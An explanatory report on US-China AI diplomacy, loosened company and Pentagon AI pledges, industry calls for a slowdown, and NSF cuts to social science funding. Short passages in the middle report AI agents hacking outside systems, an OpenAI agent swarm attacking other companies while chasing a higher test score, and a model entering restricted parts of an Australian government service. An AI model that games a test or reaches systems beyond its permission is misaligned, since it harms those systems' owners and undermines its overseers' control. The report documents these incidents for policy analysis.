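Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

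Each side wrote its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's State Council still used "AI" the next day. This small difference suggests that the two sides had not worked through a detailed text together.

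China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first in this series, but diplomats under President Biden had already met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Including AI in the trade talks means that senior officials discuss it regularly, but also that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the discussion of safety.

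At their summit, Trump and Xi didn't agree on any limits on building AI, tests that a model must pass before release, or ways for one country to check on the other. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and serve people's well-being.

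Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct evidence so far that rivalry has hindered an agreement, since it comes from the person who would have had to sign it. It isn't proof, because Trump disliked AI regulation for other reasons too and might have refused new rules even if China had had no AI industry. Xi sounded more cautious, but he made no concession, since he named no rule that China would accept.

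American AI companies had faced a similar dilemma that month, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would slow down but still worried about Chinese competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

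### What the incident channel lacks

The 1971 nuclear agreement is a useful standard for the new AI channel because it stated which events a government had to report and what it had to do next. The two governments have published neither for the AI channel. On 17 November, with the dialogue due by the end of the month, they had not said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

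OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an event. The model was American, the system was Australian, and the harm was apparently small, but the channel is supposed to cover this sort of event, in which a model goes where it shouldn't. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about a worse case, in which one government mistakes a technical failure for an attack because the two have no shared idea of what counts as an incident.

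Some people in China want firmer rules. The state broadcaster's commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, listed three jobs for the November talks in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*:

- The two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't.
- They should connect their talks to wider ones that include more countries.

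The second function would make using the channel mandatory rather than optional. According to the same account, Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

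Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention any session of the dialogue. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. This was at least a change of tone from September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

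Bessent reported the most definite result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has said how it would show the other that it was keeping to the new agreement.

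It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) about what the two countries should discuss next, and still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session by early December. Officials may have met privately, but the talks have produced no public text on testing and no definition of an incident.

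Abiri suggested that the countries next address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He is right about the limits of alerts, but a rule on releases would bring back the problem that alerts avoid, since each government would need to know that the other was enforcing it.

### Competing over safety itself

China wants to be seen as a leader in governing AI. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan to win the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the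 main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

This appeals to the many countries that were not represented in Washington or Shenzhen. It also commits Beijing to little, because no UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory. The United States has made the contest easier for China by staying out of it. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the 40 members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, which assesses research and has no power over any country.

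Few international arrangements on AI impose real duties. The clearest example is in ethics, where the United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The convention obliges countries that ratify it to protect people's rights when governments use AI and to give people a way to complain, but it exempts national security, and China is not a party. There is no equivalent agreement on AI safety. The network of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit runs useful joint tests, but it can't require companies to do anything, and China is not a member.

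Better evidence of competition over safety comes from Chinese companies. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column from 1 December, argues that they are starting to take safety more seriously. They started from a low base. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders for the most serious risks, which no major Chinese company had done before. DeepSeek paid an outside body to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba is a weaker example, because keeping its most powerful model closed may be safer but also lets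 the company charge for it.

Thorbecke points to pressure inside China as well as rivalry with America. The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, and in September it published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly covers loss of control. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape control.

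Competition over safety can do some good even if the motive is reputation, because outsiders can check the test results that companies publish. It also weakens the argument that America can't slow down because China won't be careful. But companies can stop publishing results whenever they become inconvenient. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use, and a legal requirement to test models and publish the results would be much harder to drop than a voluntary practice.

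## Have companies and armed forces loosened their ethical limits because of foreign rivals?

American AI companies wrote many of their own safety rules and, like Chinese companies, can change them without anyone's approval. Defence ministries have almost as much freedom over how they use AI. Companies and ministries have both loosened some limits since 2024. The people who made these changes gave reasons beyond the race with China, and the rival they had in mind was often another American company.

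### Rewritten pledges

| Policy | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, changed February 2025 | A list of uses Google would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list. Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, changed April 2025 | OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards brought every tracked risk down to "medium" or lower | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones |
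| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, changed February 2026 | Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Anthropic would delay only if it thought it was leading the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |

Google adopted its list of ethical limits in June 2018, after about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the new version in a blog post. They described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", and argued that democracies should lead and that companies should help to support national security. They named no country, but the reason they gave was a contest between democracies and other states, which is a form of foreign rivalry.

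Rivalry with China explains Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge better than its decision to drop its surveillance pledge. A company that thinks democracies need stronger armies has a reason to help arm them, but dropping a promise to avoid surveillance that breaks international norms does nothing for its country's position against China. Commercial rivalry would explain both changes. Microsoft and Amazon were already selling cloud services to the Pentagon without such pledges, and in July 2025 Google won one of four Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

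OpenAI's clause applies to any "frontier AI model developer", so it covers Google as much as DeepSeek. It resembles the undercutting in the Oxford model of racing, but OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed the last condition could not drive each other's safeguards down, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards in response to a company with no such rule.

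OpenAI's clause makes some sense, because closely guarding one model protects few people if anyone can already download another that explains how to make a nerve agent. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the clause's conditions are met.

Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. In the 2023 version, it foresaw relaxing its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close. By October 2024, it was willing to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In 2026 it gave up the promise to stop. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.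 These arguments concerned ordinary competitors rather than the hostile state of 2023, but the company also complained that governments had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety, so rivalry between countries played an indirect part.

Anthropic promised in return to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, so outsiders got more information but a weaker safety guarantee than before.

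OpenAI and Meta gave very different reasons for two smaller changes. When OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, it cited clearer rules and projects such as cybersecurity tools, and did not mention a rival. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence agencies from its ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama model without permission. Anyone could download Llama, so Meta's ban had restrained the American armed forces, which respect licences, more than the Chinese ones. Competition with a foreign rival is a better reason for dropping a limit in Meta's case than in any of the others discussed here.

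### The promise to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of several of these companies said they wanted to go slower, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work after security failures, without waiting for China or each other to do the same. While trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Anthropic then paused some of its training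 after agents had hacked outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

These were short pauses after accidents, and a lasting slowdown is harder to achieve. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that people in the industry increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

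On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's, with greater abilities, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

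1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay's general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Nineteen months earlier, Hassabis had helped explain why Google was dropping its weapons pledge.

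Amodei's main condition, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, was that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over authoritarian states. He wrote that if they slowed any further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

This is a tight limit. Suppose the lead is six months, and American labs work at half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have made six months' progress and the Chinese twelve, so the slowdown has used up the lead and delayed the most advanced AI by only six months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, which on his own terms is possible only if the lead grows or China slows down too. But the limit may be looser than it looks, because Chinese labs that keep up by copying American models would have less to copy.

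Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on shared tests before release would be harder, and agreeing on a limit to how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. ABC News reported that he argued a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other.

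### How the government answered

Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Unlike Amodei, he did not want to give up any of the lead over China for the sake of safety.

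David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, likewise attributed the appeal to a wish to keep control of the market, and pointed out that the same companies were still speeding up their work on new models and computing power. Neither critic is neutral, since Sacks wants American companies to race and Beijing wants Chinese ones to catch up. But both were right to judge the appeal by what the companies did next.

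On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- Developers monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack other systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works.
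- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord adds no legal duties, and none of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump had accepted a version of Amodei's first step but was less willing to accept the third. By 2 October he was turning down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although he and Xi had just agreed to set up an incident channel.

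### What the companies did next

Anthropic had invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to study its internal data and interview its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. The review ran from mid-August to late October, and Amodei published his essay about a month into it, so the finding doesn't prove that he broke his word. But it does mean that Anthropic had a lot of room to slow down.

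Competition also limited what outsiders could learn. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair concern, since publishing ways to build AI faster would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But the removal also meant that the public had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

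The first definite delays came on 30 November. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests roughly how much longer the company would accept waiting if its competitors had to wait too. Investors did not seem alarmed. Shares in Anthropic, which had just gone public, rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

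Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still ruled out a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. But he objects that when Anthropic races to the front to set a good example, it encourages everyone else to race too.

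OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way for companies to slow down together. Each lab would promise not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure would be "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab might therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

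By early December, Anthropic had delayed some of its work by a few weeks, and the two companies were still discussing how to measure a limit. Amodei gave China as his reason for not going further. But nothing Anthropic had done came close to using up a lead of several months, so some other pressure must have been keeping the companies from doing more, most likely competition with each other. In September, Martin had warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

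### The Pentagon puts speed first

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, adopted five ethical principles for military AI, promising to make the department's systems responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people remain answerable for what a system does, and engineers try to remove unintended bias and understand how the system works. The department tests each system for a defined use, and operators can switch it off if it misbehaves.

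Esper presented the principles as part of a competition. He said the United States had to adopt AI faster and lead in its military uses to keep its strategic position and win future battles.

Pete Hegseth drew a different lesson from the same rivalry in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth used the word this way, he was saying that an AI system that sometimes pursues the wrong goal is better than one that arrives late.

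He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that no supplier could forbid something the law allowed. He promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'".

Hegseth changed what officials should do when safety and speed conflict, and his main reason was foreign adversaries. He did not repeal the 2020 principles or a 2023 directive under which commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

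### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. The company refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop both limits. Amodei refused. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, however well the technology worked.

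The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either. It objected mainly to letting a company decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CBS News that the armed forces had to be prepared for what China was doing. Foreign rivalry was therefore one reason for the dispute, but control over a supplier was the larger one.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it added clearer wording on surveillance.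 If OpenAI's limits are as firm as the company claims, the Pentagon didn't need to remove Anthropic's limits to compete with China. Critics reply that OpenAI's limits largely restate existing law and policy, which the government can reinterpret or change.

Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under another law, while the case was pending. These rulings let Anthropic work with civilian agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts. The safety accord that Amodei signed at the White House that September did not resolve the argument, because its four layers of control cover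 how companies test and supervise their models, not what an army may do with them.

### A declaration that neither power signed

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Only 35 endorsed its declaration. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The declaration's 20 non-binding principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and proper training.

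The United States and China had both endorsed a similar text at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the text from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The United States therefore changed its position between 2024 and 2026, under a new president and a month after Hegseth's strategy.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves when their adversaries may not. Delegates also told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. Either could help to explain the American refusal. The administration's general dislike of international rules on AI could also explain it, even without rivalry with China.

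Ukraine signed up to the principles while fighting a war in which both sides used AI-guided drones, and it had more to lose than any other signatory from restricting its own forces. Its government evidently thought it could accept the principles and still fight, which counts against the view that they would cripple an army.

China's public position sounds cautious. In a paper for the United Nations in December 2021, China urged countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but the ban would affect very little because hardly any army would want a weapon that fits China's definition. Such a weapon must be lethal, work without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

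The Chinese armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, plan operations and control groups of drones. In 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI to carry out support missions on its own. China publishes little about how it tests and approves such systems, so outsiders can't tell whether its limits are looser than America's. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported in November 2026 hasn't changed this.

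### What restraint costs an army

An army that limits itself alone may lose to one that does not, and losing a war can do far more harm than an imperfect weapon. But while some limits put an army at a serious disadvantage, others do not weaken it at all or even help it win.

A ban on mass surveillance of a country's own citizens makes little difference to the country's strength against a foreign army. The law already lets an intelligence service watch particular suspects, although the service could argue that it would catch more spies by watching everyone. Foreign rivalry is a poor reason for Anthropic or Google to drop this limit.

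Testing and off switches usually make an army stronger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Rendall and colleagues also cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI systems with cleverly designed inputs. An army that skips tests to get a system sooner may leave it open to such manipulation. Even the principle against unintended bias is partly about accuracy, because software that mistakes farmers for fighters kills the wrong people and wastes ammunition. Hegseth's preference for speed over alignment is hardest to defend when it makes weapons less reliable, unless an army is already losing and an unreliable weapon is better than none.

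The United States can also safely keep people in charge of nuclear launches, whatever its rivals do, because a country whose missile submarines could survive a surprise attack has time to let a person decide. Rendall and colleagues note that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system.

The case for loosening limits is strongest when a limit requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a group of incoming missiles. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has a clear advantage. American policy already allows for automatic defences against sudden attacks. A country that gave up all autonomous weapons while its rivals kept them would take a large risk. Anthropic's limit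 was much narrower. It covered only the company's own models while they remained unreliable, and the Pentagon could buy from others.

In 1969 President Nixon gave up a whole class of weapon by ending America's biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Nixon's decision didn't leave the United States defenceless, because it still had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow and hard to aim. Armies would find AI much harder to give up, because they already use it to find targets and guide drones.

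## Has the priority given to AI taken research money from social science and the humanities?

A government that wants to lead in AI has to find money for it, and one way is to take it from research that seems to help less. If AI has crowded out another field in this way, four things should be true of the funder's budget:

1. The total stays about the same.
2. The other field's share falls.
3. AI's share rises.
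4. The funder gives the priority of AI as its reason.

The first condition rules out a general cut, and the fourth guards against coincidence.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine, is the best place to try this test. It has a separate department for social science, it reports what it spends on AI, and Congress has barely changed the agency's budget since 2024.

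### What social scientists have lost

The department, the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE), pays for research in economics, anthropology, linguistics, political science and parts of psychology, and for long-running surveys of how Americans vote and what they think. The American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026) puts SBE's share of federal support for academic research in the social and psychological sciences at 63%. The Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for these fields, gives a similar figure that excludes psychology. Political scientists, anthropologists and linguists have almost nowhere else in the federal government to apply for research money.

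Funding for the social, behavioural and economic sciences directorate (SBE) of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fell 31%, from $216 million in 2024 to $150 million in 2025. (American budget years begin in the previous October, and these sums leave out a statistics centre that NSF used to count as part of SBE.) In the spring of 2026 the Consortium of Social Science Associations reported a rumour that SBE would get only $50 million that year, 77% less than in 2024. President Trump had requested exactly that sum for SBE in his 2026 budget, but Congress then rejected the budget's deep cuts to NSF.

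NSF's actual plan for 2026 seems to give SBE more than the rumoured figure. Joel Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the plan cuts the social sciences by 40% from the 2024 budget. That leaves SBE with about $130 million if Widder excluded the statistics centre, or about $100 million if he included it and the centre kept its 2025 budget.

The table combines Widder's figures with those in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) and its request for the year before.

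| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total, excluding mandatory funds | 9,060 | 8,826 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| SBE | 216 | 150 | about 130 | 0 |
| AI, in all directorates | 636 | 965 | not stated | 655 |
| Technology directorate | 618 | 618 | 901 | 350 |

Congress had tried to prevent this by telling NSF, in the statement accompanying its 2026 spending law, to cut no directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. That would have left SBE with at least about $205 million, but such statements are not legally binding, and NSF ignored the instruction.

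### Where the money went

The 2025 budget comes closest to showing that AI took money from social science. Congress gave the main research account of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024. NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences lost nearly a third of its money, and NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table* for the earlier year indicates that no other research directorate's funding fell nearly as sharply. NSF's spending on AI rose 52%, from $636 million to $965 million.

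Part of that rise may come from how NSF labels research. Its AI figure is the total of whatever each directorate counts as AI, not a separate budget, so a biologist's project that uses machine learning to study proteins can add to it. NSF may also have counted differently in the two years. Even if every dollar that SBE lost went to AI, that money would have paid for only a fifth of the increase.

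In 2026 the main research account was flat again, but this time nearly every directorate lost money. The six older research directorates have lost a total of $860 million, according to Widder. Biology has fallen by 27%, geosciences by 22% and engineering by 17%. Even the computer science directorate, which pays for much of NSF's AI research, has lost more than the 5% that Congress allowed. SBE has had the largest percentage cut, but it is so small that it accounts for only about a tenth of the total loss.

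The only directorate to gain was Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which is up by 46%, or $283 million. NSF created it in 2022 to turn research into products. In August that year, Congress authorised $20 billion over five years for this directorate and $61 billion for the rest of NSF, in a law meant partly to help the country compete with China. The law authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in 2026, but Congress provided less than half of that. Widder argues that the new directorate therefore grew at the expense of the old ones, although its supporters had presented it as an addition.

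This is good evidence of crowding out, but not by AI alone. AI made up only about 12% of the technology directorate's spending in 2024, and the law reserved 41% of the directorate's budget for small businesses in 2025. The directorate's gain also equals only a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to programmes that cut across directorates, to running costs and to polar research.

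NSF withheld $1.4 billion of the research money that Congress had intended for 2026, about a fifth of the account, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). An official budget document, OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, estimates that NSF carried $1.7 billion of unspent research money past 1 October. NSF staff told *Science* they suspected that the cuts to core programmes were meant to pay for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion scheme in the technology directorate that will give research teams $10 million to $50 million a year each. NSF hasn't explained. Until it spends the money, nobody can say for certain which field gained from the 2026 cuts.

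AI can also crowd out other work within a field. Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut SBE's total from $216 million to $50 million, while raising the part that NSF classed as AI from $12 million to $15 million. SBE's spending on all other social science would have fallen by 83%.

### A request to cut almost everything

The request for 2027 does not meet the first condition of the test, because Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) as a whole by 55%. The American Institute of Physics reports that mathematics and physics would lose 67% and geosciences 58%. Biology and engineering would each lose more than 70%. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that NSF expects the share of applications it can fund to fall from 19% to 8%.

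The president's budget request would also cut AI research, by 32% from its 2025 level, according to NSF's tables. Quantum research would fall by 37%, from $365 million to $231 million. Yet a budget document quoted by Scientific American promised to maintain funding for both fields so that the United States "remains on the cutting edge". AI funding would be maintained only relative to the president's request for the previous year, which contained the same figure.

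Yet the proposed cuts are far from even. If every part of NSF lost 55%, SBE would keep about $67 million and AI would get about $433 million. The president requested no money for SBE and $655 million for AI, which would raise AI's share of the agency's budget from 11% to 17%. The proposal therefore combines a general cut with a shift of money toward AI, and for most fields the general cut is much larger. The decision to close the directorate also matters for social science.

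### Two official reasons

NSF cites competition with other countries as one reason for its new priorities. Its 2027 request referred to "unprecedented competition from other nations" and said the agency had reviewed all its work to find what would give the country a strategic advantage. It presented its AI spending as part of Trump's plan to win the AI race. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* records that in the 2026 request the administration named AI, quantum research and the technology directorate as its three "critical activities". That request proposed keeping AI and quantum funding level while cutting the agency's budget by 56%, as Axios reported in *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025).

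The White House gave a different reason for cutting social science. In its budget proposal of May 2025, it listed "woke" social, behavioral and economic sciences among the research it no longer wanted to fund, along with work on climate and clean energy. That political objection would be a reason to cut the research even if the United States were not competing with China in AI.

Politicians also attacked this research before the AI race began. In 2013, four years before China published its AI plan, Congress temporarily barred NSF from funding political science unless the work promoted US national security or economic interests.

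Competition with China also does not explain well which fields NSF has singled out. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) lists nine subjects in which NSF stopped offering its graduate fellowships in August 2026, including political science, cultural anthropology, communications, science policy and international relations. If the government were thinking only about its rivals, it would have little reason to stop training people who study how states compete.

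Linking its research to international competition did not protect NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences (SBE) from proposed cuts. In its budget request for 2026, NSF promised that the directorate's research would "reinforce America's global advantage" and contribute to work on AI, border security and the armed forces, but on the same page it proposed cutting the directorate's funding by 77%.

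The grant cancellations of 2025 also fit the political explanation better. That spring, NSF said it would end awards that didn't match its priorities, including awards on diversity and misinformation. Granted AI, a company that sells software for writing grant applications, counts 320 cancelled SBE grants worth $91 million and 839 cancelled grants worth $888 million in the science education directorate, though a vendor's blog is a weak source for exact numbers. A government worried only about falling behind in technology would not have started by cutting science education.

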